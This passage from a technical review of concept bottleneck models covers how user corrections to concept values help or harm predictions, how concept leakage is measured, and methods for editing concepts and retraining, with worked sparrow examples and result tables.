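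Fine-tuning made corrections more effective and often improved calibration, the match between the predicted probabilities and how often the predictions are right. It also worked with concept labels from an image-text model. On chest x-rays, the fine-tuned networks gained more from corrections than concept bottleneck models did; the paper's first version had claimed only that they could gain as much. However, the x-ray task favours corrections. The label is whether the image shows any finding, and the concepts are 13 other labels from the radiologist's report, so a user who fills in most of the concepts has nearly determined the label.

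### When the person correcting is sometimes wrong

In most of these experiments, the corrections are always right. Skirzyński and colleagues measured how much this matters with an artificial task, in which a network sorts cartoon robots into two kinds, Glorps and Drents, using images labelled by a known rule. In the main version of the rule, a robot gets 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears, and 8 for pointy feet. It loses 3 for knees and 2 for elbows. A total clearly above 16.5 makes it a Glorp, and about half the robots are Glorps. The network has concepts for all of these features except elbows. The images are only 32 pixels wide, and at that size its concept encoder does no better than chance on knees.

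Corrections came from three sources: the true values, a simulated expert who is right 80 per cent of the time on every concept, and a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) that is given a larger version of the picture. The program requested a correction only if it had more than a 20 per cent chance of changing the label. Skirzyński and colleagues also tried a second rule, under which only robots with an open mouth, flat feet and knees are Drents and the other 87.5 per cent are Glorps. The table gives the accuracy of the standard concept bottleneck model in per cent.

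| Rule | Concepts corrected | No correction | True values | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | At most one | 84.5 | 91.8 | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| Balanced | All | 84.5 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Drents rare | At most one | 83.9 | 95.2 | 89.8 | 84.7 |
| Drents rare | All | 83.9 | 97.3 | 90.6 | 87.5 |

An ordinary network without concepts scores 88 per cent under the balanced rule. The concept model scores about 4 points higher with perfect corrections, less than 1 point higher with a single correction from the expert, and 2 points lower when the expert corrects everything, presumably because the expert then overwrites many values that were already right. Under the second rule, always answering "Glorp" would score 87.5 per cent, so the jump from 83.9 to 95.2 is less impressive than it looks. The language model's corrections never raise the concept model above 87.5 per cent.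 A simulation with perfect corrections estimates the most that a user could contribute, and the realistic gain here is a fraction of that.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to a source's usefulness. The language model, like the expert, answers about 80 per cent of the questions correctly, but its mistakes are concentrated on the knees, where it is right half the time and where corrections are most often needed. When Skirzyński and colleagues gave the language model the expert's answers about knees and changed nothing else, its result after one correction under the balanced rule rose from 83.9 to 88.5 per cent. Giving the expert the language model's answers about knees lowered the expert's result from 88.6 to 84.0 per cent. A larger model might well identify the knees correctly, but the same problem would arise with any person or program that often misjudges the same features as the encoder.

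Even perfect corrections have little effect in some networks. ProbCBM, a variant that represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, stayed at 87.5 per cent under the second rule after one correction from any of the three sources, classifying every robot as a Glorp. A correction in ProbCBM replaces the concept's vector with a learned one for "present" or "absent", and training fits those two vectors to the concept detector's outputs. Two of the three features that matter under this rule are hard to recognise at 32 pixels, so the detector's outputs are much the same whether the feature is there or not. The two learned vectors therefore end up nearly identical, and swapping one for the other hardly changes the label predictor's input. The standard model avoids this problem because its label predictor learned from true values. The concept embedding model, which also trained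 with random corrections, rose from 86.4 to 93.2 per cent after one perfect correction.

No correction can supply a concept that is missing from the list. In another version of the task, the list had six foot shapes in place of "pointy feet", because those were the shapes in the training images. In testing, 40 per cent of the robots had one of four new shapes. With every concept corrected, the model correctly classified 92 per cent of the robots with familiar feet but only 77 per cent of the others. Its overall accuracy was still about 2 percentage points below the ordinary network's.

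Corrections can also save work instead of raising accuracy. In Skirzyński and colleagues' second task, a network checks completed sudoku boards, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. It has to be 99 per cent accurate on the boards it decides and passes the rest to a person, who can verify single concepts instead of the whole board. Work saved is the share of boards decided automatically minus the share of concepts the person had to verify. An ordinary network saved 2.6 per cent of the work, and the concept model saved 79.8 per cent before the person verified any concepts. Allowing up to three checks per undecided board raised this to 81.9 per cent, but the increase was well within the margin of error. With no limit on checks, the work saved fell to 74.5 per cent, because many boards stayed undecided even with all 27 concepts verified.

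## Why a correct edit can worsen a prediction

In the sparrow examples so far, the value for a striped chest has measured only how sure g is about the stripes. Training can put other information into the same number. Take a new pair of species in which every bird has a striped chest, but A has a short tail and B a long one. Tail length is not on the list of concepts. Suppose that after joint training g returns 0.9 for the stripes of short-tailed birds and 0.7 for the stripes of long-tailed ones. Both values are above 0.5, so a test of concept accuracy finds no mistakes, but the label predictor can use the difference:

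score for A = −8 + 10 × striped chest.

At 0.9 the score is 1 and the model returns A with a probability of 0.73. At 0.7 the score is −1 and it returns B with the same probability. A birdwatcher looks at a B, correctly sees that its chest is striped, and changes the 0.7 to 1. This removes the only information about the tail and raises the score to 2, so the model returns A with a probability of 0.88. The loss rises from 0.31 to 2.13.

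A correct edit can worsen a prediction because of leakage, which is information about the label that is present in the predicted concept values but not in the true ones. Leakage probably explains why Koh and colleagues' joint model with a very small weight on the concept loss became slightly worse when a program supplied correct concept values.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

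I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the label, c the true concept values and ĉ the predicted ones. H, the conditional entropy, is the lowest average cross-entropy that any classifier could reach with the information after the bar. In the example, the true concepts do not separate the two species, so the best possible classifier gives each a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69. With the predicted values as well, it could always be right and have a loss of 0. The leakage is therefore 0.69, the most that two equally common species allow.

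To estimate how much the predicted concepts reveal about the label beyond what the true concepts do, researchers train one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts, then subtract the second classifier's loss from the first's. On artificial data, Makonnen and colleagues found that this estimate usually fell when they hid less information in the concept values. Some estimates were negative, though the real quantity can't be, so small differences between estimates mean little.

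The definition also counts harmless extras, such as the width of the stripes if it differs between the species.

### Early evidence and missing concepts

Two papers from 2021 showed that a concept value can carry information beyond the concept it is named after. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models for the knee x-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time. Predicting the severity grade from the true value of a single concept gave a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained one-concept models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten, so their single concept value encoded most of the network's information about the grade. Independently trained models had errors between 0.58 and 0.79, close to those for the true concepts, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest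 that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that leakage can occur without joint training. They took images of handwritten digits, removed all the fours and fives, and trained g on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were absent from every remaining image, so their true values could not help to tell odd digits from even ones. Training did not reward g for encoding this distinction either, but a label predictor that they trained afterwards on g's probabilities classified 69 per cent of digits correctly instead of the expected 50. The probability of a four depends on how far an image lies from g's learned boundary, which varies with the overall shape of the digit.

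Rounding to hard concepts removes much of this information, but perhaps not all. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits.

Leakage gets worse when the concept set is incomplete. In another test, the label was positive if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. If those two agree, they determine the label. If they disagree, the label depends on the third and is equally likely to be positive or negative. A classifier given only the true values of the two concepts therefore ranks a random positive case above a random negative one 87.5 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The jointly trained model did so 99.9 per cent of the time, which was possible only because it encoded the third quantity in the values for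 the other two. Adding a spare unlabelled value to the concept layer did not solve the problem, because the model did not reliably encode the missing concept there.

Leakage arises because it can lower the training loss. Suppose g returns 0.9 for the stripes of every bird in the tail example. The label predictor then cannot separate the species, and the label loss is 0.69. Lowering the value to 0.7 for the long-tailed birds reduces the label loss by 0.38, to 0.31. The concept loss for those birds rises from −ln 0.9 to −ln 0.7, or by 0.25, which averages 0.13 over all birds. The total loss therefore falls even at λ = 1, and at λ = 0.01 the rise in concept loss adds almost nothing to it. If tail length were on the concept list, g could encode it as its own concept, and leakage would reduce the label loss much less.

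### Two leakage scores and four causes

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage one concept at a time. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

I(a; b), the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. In the tail example, the true stripes value contains no information about the species and the predicted one determines it, so the score is 1. If the model has two other concepts that do not leak, its average score is 0.33. The interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts:

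max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i) H(c_j))).

The score is above zero if, for instance, the value for stripes carries more information about the value for the eyebrow than real stripes carry about real eyebrows. Each concept has its own scores, so they also indicate which values are risky to correct. Decision trees can also be used to locate leakage.

A model can have this problem even when its ordinary accuracy is perfect. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple coloured shapes, varying only the weight on the concept loss, which was 0.1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. Replacing every predicted concept value with the true one left the first model's accuracy at 100 per cent but lowered the second's to about 33 per cent.

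To check the scores, they trained dozens of models on each of eight datasets, corrected all the concepts, and measured how far each model's accuracy fell short of that of a label predictor trained on true concept values. The concepts-task score correlated with this shortfall on every dataset, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84. For the birds, the coefficient was 0.72, compared with 0.44 for an older measure, the oracle impurity score. For a set of skin lesions, the two coefficients were 0.49 and −0.06. The interconcept score was less consistent and beat the older measure on five of the eight datasets. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models, so the concepts-task score helps in choosing between models but does not guarantee that one is safe to correct.

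Parisini and colleagues identify four main causes of leakage:

- **Too little weight on the concept loss.** Leakage falls as λ rises, but not to zero. Above roughly 10, training often fails to learn the task, or leakage increases again.
- **Concept values that can hold too much.** Raw scores leak more than probabilities, and concept embeddings have even more room for extra information.
- **An incomplete concept set.** Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
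- **A label predictor that is too simple.** This increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons. If a bird is an A when it has exactly one of two features, a linear f cannot compute the label from the true values. Joint training then pushes g to encode the answer in the concept values.

A model can leak even if correcting its concepts improves its predictions. Concept embedding models, which are trained with corrections, are an example. On the bird data, the vector for a concept's true state contained more information about the species than the vector for its false state. Correcting the concept then helps partly because it selects the more informative vector, regardless of what the concept itself contributes.

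### The case for leakage

Parisini and colleagues conclude that a task does not suit a concept-based approach if no classifier can predict the label well from the true concepts and no further concepts are available. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) rejects this conclusion in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, arguing that real concept sets are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use, and that it is better to control where the extra information goes.

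The main evidence comes from tests on the bird photographs that used only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained model identified 47.6 per cent of the birds. A hybrid model, in which g also passes 500 unnamed values to f, identified 73.3 per cent and recognised the 22 concepts about equally well. Correcting its concepts also improved its accuracy, but did not improve the accuracy of a similar hybrid with ordinary joint training.

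The difference was an extra term in the training loss, here called the full-correction loss, which is the label loss after the program replaces all the predicted concepts with the true ones. Because f then receives the true values in their usual places, the simplest solution is for f to take the concepts from there and for g to use the unnamed values for everything else. Adding the term to a concept embedding model lengthened training by only about 10 per cent.

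Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. For a hybrid model with unnamed values r, they are:

- **Sufficiency:** I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). The unnamed values hold all the information about the label that the photograph x contains and the true concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** I(y; ĉ_i | r, the other ĉ) ≈ I(y; c_i | the other c). Each predicted concept adds as much information about the label as the true concept would.

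The hybrid model also seemed to use the concepts the way the independent model does. Of the five largest weights for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average. Two independent models with different random starting points shared 4.5, while a hybrid without the full-correction loss shared 2.0 with the independent model. This is good evidence that the concepts matter in the hybrid, but the comparison doesn't measure the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights on unnamed values.

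The remaining objection is that a user cannot see what those values contribute. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that every explanation is partial when the concept set is incomplete, whether or not the model leaks. That is true of an explanation of the species but not of an explanation of the model. When f receives only hard concepts, a person can work out exactly why the model gave its label, even if the label is often wrong. She can't do this when f also receives 500 unnamed values alongside the 22 concepts.

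### When benign leakage still does harm

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, examined whether the two conditions really make corrections safe. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the paper's authors. They define the intervention harm of correcting a set S of concepts as

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅).

R(S) is the risk, meaning the average loss, after the program sets the concepts in S to their true values and leaves everything else unchanged. R(∅) is the risk before any correction. A positive η(S) means that correct edits made the predictions worse on average. In the tail example, setting the stripes to 1 raises the loss by 1.81 for each B and lowers it by 0.19 for each A. If the species are equally common, η is 0.81.

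Their theorem states that harm can exceed any limit even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The proof constructs an example with one listed concept and one missing one. In sparrow terms, let the model predict a number,

y = c + 10u,

where c is 1 for a striped chest and u is 1 for a long tail. Each feature occurs in half the birds, independently of the other. The list contains only the stripes, and g gets them wrong in 1 per cent of photographs. It also passes on one unnamed value r, which is 0 if ĉ and u are equal and 1 if they differ. The label predictor recovers u by comparing r with ĉ, and returns ĉ + 10u. Now take a bird with a striped chest and a short tail, so that y = 1:

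1. g misses the stripes and returns ĉ = 0. Since u is also 0, r is 0.
2. f concludes from r = 0 that u equals ĉ, so u = 0, and returns 0. The squared error is 1.
3. The birdwatcher corrects ĉ to 1. r is still 0, so f now concludes that u = 1 and returns 11. The squared error is 100.

The correction raises the average risk over all photographs from 0.01 to 1.00, a harm of 0.99. Sufficiency nearly holds, because the uncertainty about the tail given r and the true c is only 0.056 out of 0.69. If the weight is b instead of 10 and the error rate is p, the harm is (b² − 1) × p. Reducing p brings sufficiency closer to exact, but a large enough b can still make the harm arbitrarily large.

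Increasing b can make the harm as large as one likes, but it also spreads out the labels. With b = 10, always guessing the average would give a squared error of about 25, so a harm of 0.99 is modest in comparison. The correction leaves the share of photographs with a wrong prediction at 1 per cent. But these are the photographs in which the birdwatcher would intervene, and every time she does, she makes a small error large.

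The theorem also does not rule out that the full-correction loss could help, since the label predictor in the example is fitted to uncorrected values. Espinosa Zarlenga had already warned that no property of the concept values alone can guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends on f. Experiments are needed to determine whether training with the full-correction loss is enough.

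### Correcting some concepts but not others

The full-correction loss covers only the case where a user corrects every concept. A user facing 50 concepts will probably check only a few. The input to f then mixes true concept values with predicted ones, while the unnamed values still match the old predictions. Neither ordinary training nor the full-correction loss prepares f for such inputs. Even with a complete concept set, correcting only one of two related concepts can give f an unusual combination of values.

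Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse. For a set S of concepts already corrected and one further concept i, the penalty is

max(0, loss after correcting S and i − loss after correcting S).

The penalty is zero whenever the additional correction helps or changes nothing. With 50 concepts there are 2⁵⁰ possible sets, so the program draws five random pairs of S and i for each batch of training examples. The penalty adjusts f and the unnamed values but does not directly affect the concept predictions. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by making g predict the concepts less accurately.

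The first experiments used artificial data with five listed concepts and between 2 and 15 missing ones. Five was few enough to test all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders of making them, across 10,500 models. Without either extra loss, 84 per cent of the orders were harmful. The full-correction loss made correcting all five concepts beneficial on average, but corrections along the way could still do harm. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the largest harm along the way by up to 99.7 per cent. The monotonic loss alone was less effective at preventing harm from full correction, so the two losses complement each other. When the label depended more on missing concepts, full correction did more harm and more orders were harmful, but the largest harm along the way barely changed.

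In the bird experiment, Verghese and colleagues assembled 80 sets of 50 concepts, some much more informative about the species than others. They trained three hybrid models on each set and tested all three with the same 512 random orders of correction. The corrections came from the workers' judgements of each photograph, not from the majority vote within a species.

With ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the full-correction loss, correcting them all lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but 91.2 per cent of correction orders still passed through a state that was worse than no correction. The largest such harm averaged 0.0054. Adding the monotonic loss reduced this average to 0.0004 and the share of orders with a harmful state to 51.4 per cent. Label accuracy hardly changed, at 77.9 per cent with ordinary training, 78.2 per cent with the full-correction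 loss and 78.1 per cent with both losses. The mean squared error of the concept predictions rose slightly, from 0.141 with ordinary training to 0.156 with the full-correction loss and 0.146 with both. Harm was again greater for the less informative concept sets.

These harms are small. A rise of 0.0198 in the average loss corresponds to lowering the probability of the correct species by about 2 per cent of its value, and a rise of 0.0054 to about half a per cent. The count of harmful orders also includes tiny harms, since any state in which the average loss rises by more than a hundred-millionth counts. But the averages cover all the test photographs, so a correction could still seriously damage the predictions for a few birds. The random orders are another limitation, because a real user would choose what to check, perhaps starting with the concepts that g predicts with the least confidence.

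### Penalising information about the image

The monotonic loss leaves the extra information in place and makes f respond to it more safely. Galliamov and colleagues try to remove the information instead. Their information-bottleneck penalty, from February 2026, changes the training loss to

label loss + concept loss + β × I(x; ĉ).

The last term grows as the concept values retain more information about the photograph, so g should keep only the information needed to predict the concepts and the label. They tested two ways of approximating the term. They also tried six values of β, none of which was clearly best, and chose 0.5.

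Besides the accuracy gains described earlier, Galliamov and colleagues report less leakage and higher accuracy when concepts are corrected. With the penalty, the soft joint model's oracle impurity score on the birds fell from 4.7 to 2.0. Its accuracy, averaged over different numbers of corrected concept groups, rose from 54 per cent to about 65. On the animal photographs the same average rose from 85 per cent to about 92, although accuracy without corrections barely changed and fell slightly for some kinds of model. When they replaced 64 of the bird concepts with random values, the penalty no longer helped, and the average was 29 to 31 per cent with it and 32 without.

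Several details weaken the evidence. The average of 65 per cent for the birds is below the 73 per cent that the paper gives for the same kind of model without corrections. This conflicts with its statement that accuracy rises with each corrected group, unless the figures come from different training runs. The leakage results rely on the oracle impurity score and a related measure, the niche impurity score. Parisini and colleagues found that both were well above zero even for hard models with no leakage by their definition, and that the niche score tended to fall as leakage rose. Galliamov and colleagues also found that the basic concept models retained more information about the photograph with the penalty than without it, although the penalty is meant to reduce that information. They suggest that the models trained without the penalty had discarded useful information along with the rest.

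The penalty cannot make up for missing concepts either. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the most informative half of the bird concepts, the soft joint model's oracle impurity score rose from 4.7 to 16.3, and the penalty lowered it only to 13.2.

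## Editing the concept set or the model for all cases

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* that correcting a concept value for one photograph leaves the flaw in the concept encoder. The next twig's shadow will therefore cause the same mistake. A lasting correction has to change the parameters of g, the weights of f or the list of concepts, which affect every later photograph.

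Such an edit can fail in three ways. It may change a copy of the network while the original goes on making the decisions. It may repair one class and damage others. And the information that the user deleted may come back through a correlated concept. Suppose most training photographs of species A come from one garden, and the model has learned

score for A = −2 + 3 × striped chest + 2 × feeder + 1 × fence.

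The birdwatcher deletes "feeder" because a feeder is not part of a bird. But the feeder in that garden hangs on a fence, and "fence" still adds a point to A's score. If an engineer then retrains f on the same photographs, the weight on "fence" will probably grow to make up for the 2 that "feeder" added.

### Deleting a concept's weight

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert a trained network into a concept model. They remove its final layer, so that it turns each photograph into a list of numbers e, called an embedding. For each concept they fit a linear classifier to 50 pairs of images with and without the concept, and record the direction v perpendicular to its boundary. The concept's value for a photograph is

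(e · v) / ‖v‖².

A linear label predictor then learns to predict the classes from these values, with a sparsity penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. The concept images can come from another dataset, and an image-text model can produce v from the concept's name alone.

Concept directions can overlap. If the feeder's direction is (1, 0) and the fence's is (0.8, 0.6), a photograph with the embedding (1, 0) has a feeder value of 1 and a fence value of 0.8, even if it shows no fence. Deleting the feeder's weight then leaves part of the feeder's effect in the score.

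The converted model labelled 58.8 per cent of the bird photographs correctly, against 61.2 per cent for the original network. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 classes, 170 concepts were too few, and accuracy fell from 70.1 to 52.0 per cent. A hybrid version raised accuracy to 68.0 per cent by adding a second linear predictor that uses the embedding directly.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested edits on classes whose surroundings change between training and use. In one scenario every training photograph of a table also contains a dog, and the test photographs show tables with cats. The edit sets the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. Because this can leave the class with scores that are too low, they also tried multiplying its remaining positive weights by

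1 + (sum of deleted weights) / (sum of remaining positive weights).

For the sparrows this factor is 1 + 2/4 = 1.5. It raises the weight on the striped chest to 4.5, but it also raises the weight on the fence, to 1.5. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on the affected class over ten scenarios. The last column is for models that Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained further on photographs from the new surroundings.

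| Model | Unedited | Weight deleted | Deleted and rescaled | Trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | 65.6 | 68.6 | 75.0 | 85.9 |
| Hybrid | 65.7 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 86.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the rescaling. For keyboards, deletion alone lowered accuracy from 62 to 58 per cent, and rescaling raised it to 72. Some of this gain may come from a greater tendency to predict the affected class for any photograph, since these figures leave out photographs of the other classes. The hybrid gains less, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute to information about the deleted concept that remains in the direct path from the embedding.

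### Can people pick the right concepts?

In those scenarios the experimenters knew which concept was misleading. For a user study, Yuksekgonul and colleagues recruited 30 volunteers, mainly machine-learning practitioners and researchers, and gave each nine models to edit. The screen listed the classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. The volunteers had to delete concepts that might hinder the model in the real world. They did not know what was wrong with the training data and saw no accuracy figures until the end.

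On average, the volunteers deleted 3.65 concepts per model in 34 seconds, which raised accuracy on the affected class from 62.0 to 71.9 per cent. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4 per cent, so the choice of concepts mattered. A program that used the test data to pick the most helpful deletion at each step reached 74.0 per cent, and further training on the new surroundings reached 82.4 per cent. The volunteers' edits helped the hybrid model about as much as the plain one, raising its accuracy from 64.2 to 73.6 per cent. All 30 volunteers raised the average accuracy of their nine models, but only eight improved every model.

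This study also reports accuracy over all five classes, which allows an estimate of side effects. In the hybrid model for keyboards, the affected class gained 26.8 points. With equal numbers of test photographs per class, that alone should raise overall accuracy by 5.4 points, but the actual rise was 4.7. The other four classes therefore lost a little under one point on average. The same calculation for forks gives a loss of about one point.

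In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) edited weights to correct mistakes in which the concept values were right but the weights led to the wrong class, such as a grasshopper labelled as a cricket. In that example, they raised the weight of the concept "a green color" for the correct class and lowered it by the same amount for the wrong one. Five such edits changed 10 of the 4.5 million weights in the final layer. They corrected the predictions for 38 photographs and made 17 correct predictions wrong, which raised accuracy on the ten classes involved by 4.2 percentage points. However, the researchers kept edits that turned out to be beneficial, so an untested edit may well introduce more errors than it corrects.

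### When deletion fails

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) reports much worse results from deletion. Six people marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the birds in Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. The table shows the percentage accuracy of post-hoc models on the worst-performing combination of class and context, for Waterbirds and for MetaShift, the image collection used in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' scenarios.

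| Dataset | Original | Concepts deleted | Deleted, then retrained | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

Enouen and Galhotra suspect that these models, which had only about 10 to 30 concepts, relied too much on the background and too little on the birds' own features, so deletion left little information for classifying the birds. A different kind of concept model, with 100 to 200 concepts, gained about 2.5 points from deletion on both datasets. Results for the post-hoc models also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 15 points after deletion.

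The retrained model relied on the background again. Before the edit, "forest" and "tree" were among the five most important concepts for land birds. After deletion and ordinary retraining, "bamboo" was among the five, and "water" had become important for water birds. The background still helped predict the type of bird in the training photographs, so retraining favoured any concept that revealed it.

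CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's own method, changes the training data's influence instead. It records the values of the deleted concepts for every training photograph and pairs them with the photograph's label. It makes a second set of pairs by shuffling the labels, and trains a classifier to estimate the probability η that a pair comes from the shuffled set. Each photograph then gets the weight

η / (1 − η).

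A land bird in a forest is a typical pair, so η might be 0.3 and the weight 0.43. A land bird at sea looks like a shuffled pair, so η might be 0.8 and the weight 4. The program also blends pictures of the deleted concepts into typical photographs. Together, these changes make the background a weaker predictor of the label. After retraining, the most important concepts were all features of birds. User feedback can also be added to training as a loss term.

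Editing a post-hoc model does not change the original network's final layer. The edit therefore affects decisions only if the engineer replaces the original network with the post-hoc model, which may be less accurate.

### Estimating the result of retraining

Editing g as well as f normally means retraining both. Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate the outcome of retraining with influence functions, which predict how trained parameters would change if the training data changed. For removing one example z, the estimate is

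new θ ≈ θ + H⁻¹ × (slope of the loss for z at θ).

H, the Hessian, measures how quickly the slopes of the total loss change as the parameters change. For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ and is trained on four values, 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the loss for a value z is ½(θ − z)², training ends at the mean, θ = 3. To remove the 6, the program computes the slope of its loss, 3 − 6 = −3, divides it by H, and adds the result to θ. H is 4 because each value contributes 1, so the estimate is 3 − 0.75 = 2.25, while the true mean of the other three values is 2. The estimate is off because H still includes the removed value, and the error is smaller when that value is one of thousands.

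Removing a concept is harder because the encoder then has one output fewer, and its old and new parameters no longer match up. Hu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Give the new encoder a row of zeros in its final layer where the deleted concept used to be, so that both versions have the same shape.
2. Add up the slopes of the concept losses over all photographs and all remaining concepts, and compute new g = g − H_g⁻¹ × (sum of slopes), holding the extra row at zero.
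3. Run the training photographs through the new g, with 0 as the value of the deleted concept.
4. Add up the slopes of the label loss at these new concept values, and compute new f = f − H_f⁻¹ × (sum of slopes).
5. Drop the row of zeros and the deleted concept's weights in f.

The second step works because training had ended where the slopes for all concepts summed to zero. Without the deleted concept, the remaining slopes no longer sum to zero, and the update moves g towards the point where they do. Setting a concept's value to 0 can replace deleting it because f is linear, so a concept with the value 0 adds nothing to any score.

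Inverting H takes a lot of computation for a large network, and H may have no usable inverse. Hu and colleagues therefore use a faster approximation and add a small constant to its diagonal. They removed one random concept from the knee model and ten from the bird model, and also tested on a set of celebrity faces. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

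| Dataset | F1, retrained | F1, estimated | Minutes, retrained | Minutes, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knees | 0.845 | 0.840 | 258.8 | 2.4 |
| Birds | 0.781 | 0.779 | 87.2 | 0.6 |
| Faces | 0.378 | 0.376 | 355.9 | 2.5 |

The estimate is more than a hundred times faster, and the loss in F1 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Without the approximation of H, the method took about twice as long and scored 0.015 to 0.021 lower.

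The edited and retrained models could have similar scores and still make different predictions. F1 is also insensitive here, because removing even the ten most influential bird concepts lowered it by only a little over 0.025. Hu and colleagues report no results for individual classes, so side effects on a few species could go unnoticed.

The same approach can correct concept labels in the training data. When Hu and colleagues changed one concept label in 3 per cent of the bird photographs, the estimated model scored 0.796 and the retrained one 0.797. The program could deal with the twig's shadow in this way, by adding the birdwatcher's corrected photograph to the training set and updating g. A single photograph among thousands would barely change the parameters, though, so she would probably need to supply many.

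Removing whole examples matters mainly for privacy. To test removal, Hu and colleagues used a score that tends to be higher for photographs the model has trained on. The score averaged 0.064 for 200 training photographs and 0.049 for 200 new ones. After the program removed the training photographs, their average fell to 0.052, closing about four fifths of the gap.

Each update is an approximation, so errors could build up over a series of edits. Lin and colleagues, who extended the method to adding examples, corrupted 10 per cent of the bird data and repaired it in ten rounds, starting each round from the previous round's result. For removed examples, final accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of retraining. For concepts, the gap was larger, but it did not grow from round to round. Both papers say the method extends to adding concepts, but their derivations and experiments cover only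 removing them.

These edits change both g and f, so they reach the network that makes the decision. But they don't stop the model from relying more on the fence. If retraining without "feeder" would increase the fence's weight, an edit that approximates retraining well will increase it too. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) distinguishes the aim of matching a retrained model from that of erasing a concept. The method in *ICED* (2026) aims to erase a concept by masking it and its synonyms and pushing its representation away from those of the other concepts in the image. For "feeder", it might also mask "bird table", but not "fence".

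### Distilling an edit back into the original network

*Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes CBM-HNMU, a three-stage method that lets a user keep the original network and edit it through a readable approximation. The method concentrates on a few classes that the network often confuses.

The method starts by building a concept model that imitates the network on those classes. A program extracts image patches that correspond to patterns in an inner layer, and an image-text model scores them against phrases written by a language model. A linear predictor then learns to reproduce the network's outputs from these scores. Next, the program looks for concepts that lowered the score of the correct class or raised the score of a wrong one on validation images, and sets the weights of the most harmful ones to zero.

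Finally, the original network trains on the outputs of a combined teacher (distillation). The teacher keeps the network's old probabilities for classes outside the confused group and divides the remaining probability within the group according to the edited concept model. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a sword lily probabilities of 0.5 for bougainvillea, 0.4 for sword lily and 0.1 for rose, and only the first two are in the confused group. If the edited concept model gives 0.3 to bougainvillea and 0.7 to sword lily, the teacher divides the group's total of 0.9 into 0.27 for bougainvillea and 0.63 for sword lily, and keeps 0.1 for rose.

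Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points in every reported comparison, across six networks and up to five datasets. On the bird images, most gains were below 0.7 points. Xiong and colleagues also tested randomly chosen concepts. In the six comparisons they report, these random edits still produced about 40 per cent of the gain on average, presumably because distillation on the validation images helps by itself. Choosing the right concepts therefore added about 0.4 points.

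The edit changes the deciding network, but it also affects predictions for classes outside the confused group. In three networks for classifying flowers, 52 of the 144 corrected photographs were unrelated to the confused classes, although the teacher had copied the old probabilities for such photographs. The count leaves out any new mistakes. The gains were fairly stable while the confused group made up less than a quarter of the classes, but fell sharply when it included all of them, because a small concept model imitates the network poorly on so many classes.

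Distillation changes the network's outputs, but the network can still use the deleted concept or features correlated with it. In one example, the score for the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower" fell from 0.11 to 0.05. No person chooses the edits. Thirty paid volunteers only judged whether the selected concepts were cues for the true class, the false class or both.

### Editing the weights without named concepts

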